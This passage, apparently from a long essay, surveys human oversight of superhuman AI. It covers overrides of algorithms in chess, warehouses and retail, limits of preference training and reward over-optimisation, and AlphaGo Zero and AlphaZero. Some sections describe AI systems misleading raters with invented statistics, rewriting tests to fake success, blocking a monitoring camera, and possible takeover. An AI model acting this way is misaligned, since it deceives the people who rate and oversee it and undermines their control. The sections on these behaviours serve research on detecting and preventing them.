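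The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons involved both explanations and feedback, and no experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that recorded every decision, and found that people followed the better-performing AI more closely over time when they had informative signals. That is useful, but it doesn't show that people learned to correct the AI.

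Outside a laboratory, overriding a system can also prevent people from finding out whether it was right. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan of someone who sees results only when he acts. For example, a doctor who overrules a machine's advice to take a biopsy may never learn whether the biopsy would have found anything. In some situations, even a perfectly rational person in this position never learns how good the machine is and never stops overruling it occasionally. A dispatcher who changes a system's planned route has a similar problem, because he finds out how long his own route took but not how long the system's would have taken.

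### Chess players with engines

In June 1998, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both men could consult a chess program during the game. Kasparov called this advanced chess and hoped that human strategy and machine calculation would produce better games than either could alone. People later called such human-computer teams centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth.

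For a while, combining people with chess programs seemed to work. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and programs to enter. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported at the time that two American amateurs, playing as ZackS, won the first in a field that included grandmasters with computers and human helpers. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used a machine badly.

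*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human–machine teams won all of these tournaments, although chess programs were already superhuman. But lists of the winners give the second tournament to Hydra, a chess computer from the United Arab Emirates.

The teams' advantage may have been small even then. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their mistakes.

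A person could still add something when engines had recognisable blind spots. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which engines favoured a line that would have left Edwards a pawn ahead in a drawn endgame. His opponent could have drawn by setting up a blockade, but this lay too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Edwards found a different move and won. Human research ought to count for most in correspondence chess, because players have days to think about each move and may use engines.

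Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. He reports that strong tournaments now regularly finish without a win, which he attributes to engines that use neural networks. In freestyle chess, a human team called Intagrand still won a 30-entrant event in 2014, according to The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*. At a similar event in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best human–machine team came third.

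Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) write in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that as the gap between person and engine widens, the person has fewer chances to improve the engine's move but can still spoil it as easily as before, so human intervention becomes an "asymmetric error channel". They add that people may remain useful in other ways. Krakowski and colleagues studied chess tournaments and found that once strong engines were involved, skill at chess mattered less and skill at choosing and configuring the engines mattered more.

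Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how much a weaker partner could contribute. They paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. When the two programs chose different moves, a third program picked between them. Playing alone against the engine Stockfish, Maia scored 40 percent of the available points, and a version of Leela about as strong as Maia scored 35 percent. The team scored up to 50 percent when a much stronger chess engine picked between their moves. It scored 54 percent with a network trained specifically to choose between the partners, even though that network was given only the board position and not the two moves.

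The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both ways of choosing moves still improved on Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two larger gaps. There, only a chooser that could simulate the rest of the game, including the opponent's actual replies, still got useful moves from Maia, and it chose them rarely. So a much weaker player sometimes has the better move, but would need to know when, and no real user can look up an opponent's future moves.

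### Packers and merchants

Chess engines have all the relevant facts, because both players can see the whole board. Systems in warehouses and shops often don't, which gives their users a better reason to override them.

Alibaba's packers put together the orders that its pickers collect. An algorithm tells them which items go into which box, and in what order, so as to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and that this slowed packing down overall. They distinguish two kinds of departure:

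- In an information deviation, the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't. The algorithm ignores the fact that some items fold or compress, so a packer may be able to squeeze a coat into a smaller box than it prescribed.
- In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. The items may fit the box only in one awkward arrangement, for instance, so he takes a larger box instead.

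Overrides of the first kind improve on the algorithm's answer. Overrides of the second kind use more cardboard and take longer, because the packer has to change boxes. But the algorithm's plan is part of the problem, because a plan that fills the box well isn't the best one for a packer who can't carry it out quickly.

Sun and colleagues adapted the algorithm to the packers. They trained a model to predict which packages a packer would probably move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They then assigned orders at random to the old algorithm or the new one. The trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to another summary of the study (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022). In that summary, packers moved 30.1 percent of the targeted packages to a larger box under the old algorithm and 24.5 percent under the new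 one. The accepted version of the paper gives 29.5 and 23.8 percent. Packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 percent in both the summary and the paper.

Nobody explained anything to the packers, and it's hard to see how an explanation would have helped with complexity deviations, because a packer who is struggling to close a box already knows why the algorithm chose it. For information deviations, it would help him to know that the system treats every item as rigid, but he would need to be told this only once, not with every package.

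Shop merchants override recommendations much more often. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that in a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24 percent of the time. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on products in decline. A new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so what a merchant hears from customers or suppliers counts for more. By the time a product is in decline, the tool has years of data, and the merchant may be reluctant to give up on the product.

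Fildes and colleagues (2009) found a similar mixture in more than 60,000 demand forecasts at four companies, where staff could adjust the figures that a statistical program produced. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. This is probably because people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a promotion planned for next month, and small ones when they just want some say in the forecast. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, which seems to reflect optimism.

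None of these systems was superhuman in a strict sense, since nobody compared the car-parts tool, for example, with the best merchant in the world. The pattern should still carry over to superhuman systems, because a stronger system makes fewer reasoning mistakes for the user to correct but still lacks the information that only the user has.

Some overrides also reflect a difference in goals. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research by Ibanez and colleagues on doctors who rearranged their queue of cases to do similar ones together. This spared them the effort of switching between kinds of case, but it could make them less productive in the long run. The system's designer has to decide whether the doctors' effort counts, and whether such an override is a mistake depends on that decision.

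### Amazon's staffing software

A dispute at Amazon shows that good overrides can be hard to tell from bad ones. In 2026 the company was testing software that moves warehouse workers between jobs as the number of packages changes. One system, Full Facility Load Balancing, reassesses staffing about every three minutes. Internal documents projected that it could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. Amazon calls these figures inaccurate and says they came from hypothetical models.

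In July, Business Insider reported that some managers were bypassing the software. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the report in detail. Managers ignored the software's recommendations, kept more staff than it allowed and altered time records to hide the extra hours. They also asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement at one site, a manager demanded that it stop immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes.

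The managers complained that the software overreacted to brief lulls and took people away from urgent work. One said its changes left packages circulating round the building when they should have gone out the first time. Another asked whether it took into account that one of his workers, a very large man, could clear a backlog much faster than a small 67-year-old colleague. Managers generally thought the warehouse changed too quickly for an algorithm to follow, as BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also reports.

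Amazon's planners argued in internal documents that good staffing recommendations were necessary but not enough, because old habits and manual changes would weaken even the best model. They also argued that nobody could measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that the company's plans made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026.

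Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said that it was testing the software at a small number of American sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. According to Amazon, the messages came from a few managers in a channel meant for feedback on the pilot, and one of the documents was an early plan that didn't describe the current system. The company also said the problems were not widespread or persistent.

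The argument about measurement is partly right, because if managers change most of the recommendations, the results mostly reflect the managers' decisions, and the software may get the blame or credit for them. But Amazon could measure its software without enforcing it everywhere. It could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, let managers override them on others, and compare the results, much as Alibaba did with its packages. That would also test the managers' claim that they have information the software lacks. Until someone publishes such a comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the overrides cost Amazon money or protected it from the software's mistakes.

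Giving a reason for each recommendation would probably not have settled the dispute either. The managers wanted to know whether the software took certain facts into account, such as differences between workers. They could learn that from a list of its inputs, and if something important was missing, Amazon would need to fix the software.

### Users who stop paying attention

Users can also do too little. In the experiment behind Dell'Acqua's warning about "falling asleep at the wheel", 181 professional recruiters judged 44 CVs. Some got recommendations from an AI whose quality he randomly varied. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each CV and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

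A recruiter who has stopped reading can't contribute what he knows, and a better AI may not make up for the loss. The car-parts merchants failed differently, because they would have made more money by interfering less.

Inattention matters little when users have nothing to add, as with a modern chess engine, but it does harm when they are supposed to catch something the system can't detect. An employer who keeps a recruiter in the process for that purpose, then provides an AI that is nearly always right, makes the recruiter's job very hard to do well. Telling recruiters to be vigilant is unlikely to help much, since they will read hundreds of CVs without finding anything the AI missed.

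### Advice for people who won't always follow it

Most planning software looks for the decisions that would be best if people carried them all out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose looking for the advice that works best given how often people follow it. In their model, a user follows the system's policy with probability θ and otherwise does what he would have done anyway:

what happens = θ × (the system's policy) + (1 − θ) × (the user's usual policy)

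The system then chooses its advice to get the best results from this mixture, and not from its own policy alone.

Suppose a driver's usual route takes 50 minutes. A route planner finds a back road that takes 30 minutes if he turns off before a low bridge, but 90 if he misses the turning and has to go back. It could also recommend the motorway, which takes 40 minutes and needs no second instruction. The table shows the average time for each recommendation if the driver follows each instruction with the same probability.

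| How often the driver follows an instruction | Planner recommends the back road | Planner recommends the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% of the time | 37.4 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 80% of the time | 43.6 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 60% of the time | 52.4 minutes | 44 minutes |

At 80 percent, for example, the driver starts down the back road 80 percent of the time. The rest of that trip takes 30 minutes four times out of five and 90 minutes otherwise, for an average of 42. On the other 20 percent of days he takes his usual route, at 50 minutes, so his overall average is 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 50 = 43.6 minutes.

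The back road is the better advice only if the driver follows instructions more than about 83 percent of the time. At 60 percent, recommending it is worse than giving no advice and leaving him on his usual 50-minute route. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from a plan can make the results arbitrarily worse than both the system's own policy and the user's old habits, because a plan may depend on later steps that never happen.

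The paper also shows that a computer can find the best advice about as easily as it could solve the original problem. The method needs estimates of what users would do without advice and how often they follow it. The paper discusses versions in which these vary or are uncertain, but they may also shift once the advice changes. A driver who notices that the planner has started recommending the motorway may trust it more, or may decide to trust his own knowledge of the back roads instead.

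Such advice isn't the best plan, and the user may not know that. The same is true of a plan that a system chooses because it needs less explaining. But here developers can base the change on how people actually behave and check that it improves the results, as Sun and colleagues did.

### Limiting overrides and dividing the work

A company can also limit how far users may change the system's output. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only very slightly. A tight limit therefore seems likely to satisfy users without reducing accuracy much.

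Limiting the size of overrides could backfire. In the forecasts that Fildes and colleagues studied, small adjustments reduced accuracy while large ones improved it, so a size limit would keep the harmful changes and block the useful ones. It would make more sense to base the limit on what the user is likely to know. The car-parts retailer could let merchants change recommendations freely for new products and require a specific reason for old ones. Amazon could ask its managers which fact the software had missed, which would also give its engineers a list of things to add.

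A third approach is to give people and the system separate cases or separate parts of the job. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis divided the work in advance. These showed a gain of 0.22 standard deviations over the better partner, which could easily be due to chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the work also did better than those that didn't, though this too is only a correlation.

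*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI did better than 78 percent of them by one common measure of accuracy, but giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. The AI's help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it made readings less accurate when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore suggests letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and having doctors read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure.

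Like the rule that Cohen and colleagues applied to the visual puzzles, this works only if the system's confidence is low when it is wrong. The cases that are hardest for a superhuman system may also be even harder for people, so passing them to a person could make the results worse. A better test is whether people do better than the system on that kind of case. A company can find this out by having people and the system each handle some of those cases, then comparing the results in its own records. With a route planner, people might do better on deliveries where the customer has left a note about a locked gate, so they would handle those and leave the planner's order for the other 190 stops unchanged.

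## Does training on human feedback hold a system back?

Unlike an override, human feedback can stop a system from learning to produce a good output. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo by asking Go professionals to score its moves, the professionals would probably have given move 37 a low score, and AlphaGo would have become less likely to play similar moves.

More generally, a system that learns from people's approval learns what they recognise as good, so it can't learn to do things that they consistently mistake for bad. It can still learn to do things the raters can't do themselves, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found, such as a path through a large maze. The timing of the rating also matters, since a professional who had watched the rest of the game before scoring move 37 might have scored it much higher.

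### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it worked. A single neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start out random, so at first both are useless. The training then repeats four steps:

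1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, which usually finds a better move than the network alone would choose.
2. At the end of the game, the program works out the winner from the rules.
3. A computer adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result.
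4. The improved network guides the search in the next games, so the search finds better moves still.

For each position, the third step tries to make this number small:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the search's. The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, as AlphaGo did with move 37, and the search then settles on that move. The second part of the formula is about 9.2, compared with 0.7 if the network had given the move a probability of one half. The adjustment therefore raises the network's probability for the move without using anyone's opinion of it, and the search will look at similar moves sooner in later games.

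After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. This result exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues estimate that two changes to the design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

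They also made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design to imitate human games. It correctly predicted 54.3 percent of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0 percent for the network that learned from self-play. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn. Its network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, and this was evidently more useful than predicting experts' moves.

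Go programs that learned from human games could still become far stronger than people, though. Another version, AlphaGo Master, started from human games, improved through self-play, and beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat Master by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games probably made Master somewhat weaker, but it may explain only part of the gap, because Master also used features that its programmers had designed by hand.

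### Silver and Sutton's ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI in general. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores a system's action without seeing its consequences. They argue that this usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues.

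Silver and Sutton would rather use "grounded" rewards, which depend on what happens after the system acts. An expert who rates a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is giving a grounded reward. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. Their best example outside games is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

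They make a similar argument about reasoning. A system trained 5,000 years ago on people's thinking might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. In each case people corrected the mistake by testing their ideas against the world, which a system that only imitates them can't do. According to *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated his view that dependence on human data limits language models when WIRED interviewed him in April 2026.

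Silver and Sutton argue for this claim but don't test it, and their word "impenetrable" is probably too strong. Raters can run a program before they score it, or ask another system to look for mistakes. They can also change their minds after seeing the results. The argument is most convincing where the consequences are easy to measure and the raters share the same wrong intuition, as the commentators did about AlphaGo's move 37.

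### How preference training works

Most people who use a chatbot want something that has no score, such as a clear summary or a polite letter. Developers therefore often rely on preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF. It usually works like this:

1. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, often from examples that people wrote.
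2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
3. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

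The reward model usually turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73 percent, and if A scores three points more, it is 95 percent.

Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer during training. The language model therefore learns from a prediction of people's opinions, so training can fail if the reward model incorrectly predicts what people like, or if people like the wrong answers.

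The first kind of failure can be very simple. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that rewarding a model only for writing longer answers reproduced most of the improvement from preference training. People had tended to choose longer answers, and the reward models had learned this preference too readily.

### Choosing the best of 60,000 answers

A language model trained for too long against a flawed reward model can keep getting higher scores while its answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons made by the gold model, optimised answers against the smaller models, and then scored the results with the gold model.

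In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks its favourite. In the other, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold model's scores:

- for best-of-n, gold score = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(α − β log d)

The distance d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from what the original model would write. It is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. The constant α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain. Both constants depend on the reward model.

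For best-of-n, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. These values are only for illustration, but they give a curve of the right shape:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers is only about as good as choosing from four. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving. Once the set of answers is large enough, adding more makes it increasingly likely that the highest-scoring answer is one whose score is too high.

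Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, with a curve of the same form.

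Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more data would help. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, they found that the greatest possible gain grows roughly like this:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

More comparisons therefore raise the limit, but slowly. A developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000, to raise the limit by about 40 percent. Letting the model move further from its starting point doesn't help once K exceeds roughly log M, and may cause over-optimisation.

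In one test, Aouad and colleagues randomly made about a third of the comparisons wrong, and the gain still grew in much the same way. This suggests that careless raters are a smaller problem than raters who share a mistake. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if nearly every professional prefers P7 to P10, a million more comparisons will only reinforce the reward model's low score for P10. Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues could measure the effect of shared mistakes, because they treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

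### Learning to convince the rater

Preference training can also teach a model to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters, who could run and test it, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

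Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. In every case the trained model won more approval but hardly became more accurate.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after training |
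|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the second reward model, raters were less accurate than random guessing. The trained model invented statistics that convinced them, and its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read, but they often passed all the tests the raters wrote. The raters were making an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs than before.

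*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) makes these results look much weaker. Chandna and colleagues found that the code had cut off some of the inputs. They argue that this prevented the model from learning to give right answers and left persuasion as the easiest way to earn a reward. They reran the experiment in the first row of the table. With a newer model and a slightly more realistic set-up, the cheating disappeared, though the model still learned little. When they also fixed the bugs, training made the model much more accurate.

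Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the other two experiments, although they found that the code had also cut off about 35 percent of the programming prompts. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. OpenAI had already shown with its "sneaky" prover that a model can learn to do this when developers reward it for convincing wrong answers.

These experiments suggest that persuasion is a problem mainly when a model can sound right more easily than it can be right. A model that can find the correct answer will often win approval by giving it. When neither the model nor the rater can answer a question, training can only reward what sounds good. A superhuman system can answer more questions, but its raters are also less able to tell which ones it can't.

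### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided human raters for much of its training by giving its model problems with answers that a program could check. It began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned without human examples of reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). R1-Zero earned rewards for using the required format and for correct answers, judged by comparing answers or running code. DeepSeek didn't use a neural reward model because it had found that models learned to exploit one in large-scale training.

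R1-Zero became good at reasoning, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. Its training did not reward readability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 to fix this. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational style, then added a reward for sticking to one language.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that the language reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance". R1 still performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, so making its text readable did it little harm. The loss seems smaller than in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment, where the more readable model kept only half of its gain in accuracy.

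DeepSeek also used human preferences, in a final stage that made R1 more helpful and less harmful after it had learned to reason by training on problems with checkable answers. This division is sensible because a program can check whether an equation balances, and people can judge whether an answer is rude. The division doesn't help with long reports or business plans, where correctness matters a lot but no program can check it.

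### Someone has to choose the goal

Unlike most tasks, Go has a win condition that is exactly what its players want. A route planner can minimise driving time, but its owner may also care about fuel, overtime and whether the drivers resign. Someone has to decide how much each of these matters, and a system can't learn this by planning more routes.

Silver and Sutton accept this. In their proposal, a user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn that request into a combination of measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then report whether she was satisfied, and the system would adjust the combination. They think a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

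Training a system on people's ratings of results, instead of their ratings of plans, avoids much of the limit set by human judgment. Someone following an exercise plan, for example, would rate her own fitness, so a plan that looks absurd to a trainer could still earn a high reward if it works. But someone has to wait for the results, which is hard when they take years or when a failure would do serious damage. An engineer can't safely test a bridge design by asking people to drive over the finished bridge. For decisions like these, people have to judge the plan in advance, even if they sometimes reject a better one.

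### Systems also game measured results

A system trained without human raters still has an incentive to cheat. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a computer game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly, because that earned more points than playing as intended. A measured result can be as poor a stand-in for what people want as a rater's opinion. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes profit, exam results and "likes", all of which people already know how to inflate.

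Language models do this with programming tasks too. A model that should fix a program may instead change the testing software to report a success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, describes Anthropic research in which models that learned such tricks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. The three studied whether this also happens outside a company's own training system, and their title indicates that it does to some extent.

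Paul Christiano, who led early work on preference training at OpenAI, returned to this worry in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them.

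In an interview that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said that better graders and fixes for known tricks would help for the next few generations of models. But he didn't think any single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

His forecast concerns general systems that can act widely in the world, whereas a route planner that games its score will mostly produce bad routes. But his warning is a good reason to doubt that training on measured results is always the safer choice. A system that learns only from results can earn the same reward for cheating as for finding a brilliant strategy.

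### Approval in advance

Some researchers would keep human judgement in the training for this reason, even if it prevents the system from finding some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for an early step if it leads to a reward later. With MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help in future:

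reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Suppose an AI system has to write tests for a program and then write the program, and earns one point if the program passes. The program passes thorough tests 60 percent of the time and trivial tests every time. Under ordinary training, thorough tests earn an average of 0.6 points and trivial tests earn 1, so the system learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, the later point doesn't count towards the choice of tests. Instead, an overseer reads the tests and might give the thorough ones 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.1, so the system learns to write thorough tests.

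Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a programming task like this one, on loan decisions and in a simple grid world. Ordinary training led to cheating that took several steps, which MONA prevented even though the overseer couldn't detect it. In the grid world, an ordinary agent learned to block the camera monitoring it. A MONA agent has no reason to do this, because blocking the camera earns no approval and the later benefit doesn't count toward its reward.

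MONA's measured drawback was a lower training reward, which matters little because ordinary training had gained the extra points by cheating. But the overseer in these tasks had a fair idea of what a good step looked like, so the experiments are weak evidence about how much MONA would lose in tasks where the best steps look wrong to people. In Go it could lose a lot, because P10 would have earned no reward for AlphaGo's later win, and an overseer who thought like Redmond would have preferred P7.

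The method also doesn't stop the system from cheating within a single step, for example by writing tests that only look thorough. Farquhar and colleagues consider such cheating easier to deal with than a trick spread over many steps. The evidence on persuasive answers suggests it could still be hard to deal with if the overseer has little time or knows much less than the system.

Developers can adjust how much of a system's foresight comes from approval and how much from results. A Go program needs no approval, because people only want it to win and a bad move does no harm outside the game. An AI system with access to a company's bank accounts is a much better candidate for MONA, since its owner might reasonably prefer missing some profitable strategies to learning only afterwards how the system made money.

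How much human approval holds a system back also depends on how much the overseer knows. He could use a strong engine to play out the continuations of a strange move before scoring it, or study games such engines have already played. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero's strategies changed how people play chess and Go, so a professional today might approve moves that a professional in 2016 would have rejected.

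## Can people learn from what a superhuman system knows?

Teaching people is a separate reason to explain a superhuman system. Even if the system works well without users understanding it, those who learn from it get better at the task and can use what they learned when the system is off. An explanation meant to teach doesn't have to improve the user's current decision, as long as it improves later ones.

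People can learn from a superhuman system only if its knowledge is in a form they can understand. AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess from the rules alone, so its training didn't push it towards human ideas.

### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's network had developed such ideas anyway. The network processes a chess position in about 20 layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a human concept from one layer's list:

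prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the layer's numbers, and a computer chooses the weights w and the constant b using 100,000 positions for which the right answer is known. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, a further step turns the sum into a probability. McGrath and colleagues tested each probe on 30,000 other positions. They also tried probes on the bare board and on an untrained network to check that a successful probe was detecting something AlphaZero had learned.

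"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" tested whether human chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's internal activations. It took concepts from the hand-written formula in an old version of Stockfish and added 116 more. Probes, which are simple models trained on those activations, could predict many of the concepts well, including whether a player was in check and whether the opponent threatened mate in one. Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then quickly became much easier.

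AlphaZero also seems to have learned in a sensible order. The number and type of pieces on each side began to predict its evaluations early, while king safety and mobility started to matter much more around 32,000 training steps. By 128,000 steps, its implicit piece values were close to those in beginners' books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between early versions before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

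A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. Probes can find only the concepts that researchers already know to look for. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of what they found in the later layers.

A learner should also be careful about which of AlphaZero's habits to copy. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and looked at its reply to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave a different reply a probability nearly as high. Experts consider the two replies equally good. Someone who studied only one of these networks might have concluded that its preferred reply was better, when the preference was an accident of training.

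### Finding concepts that people don't have

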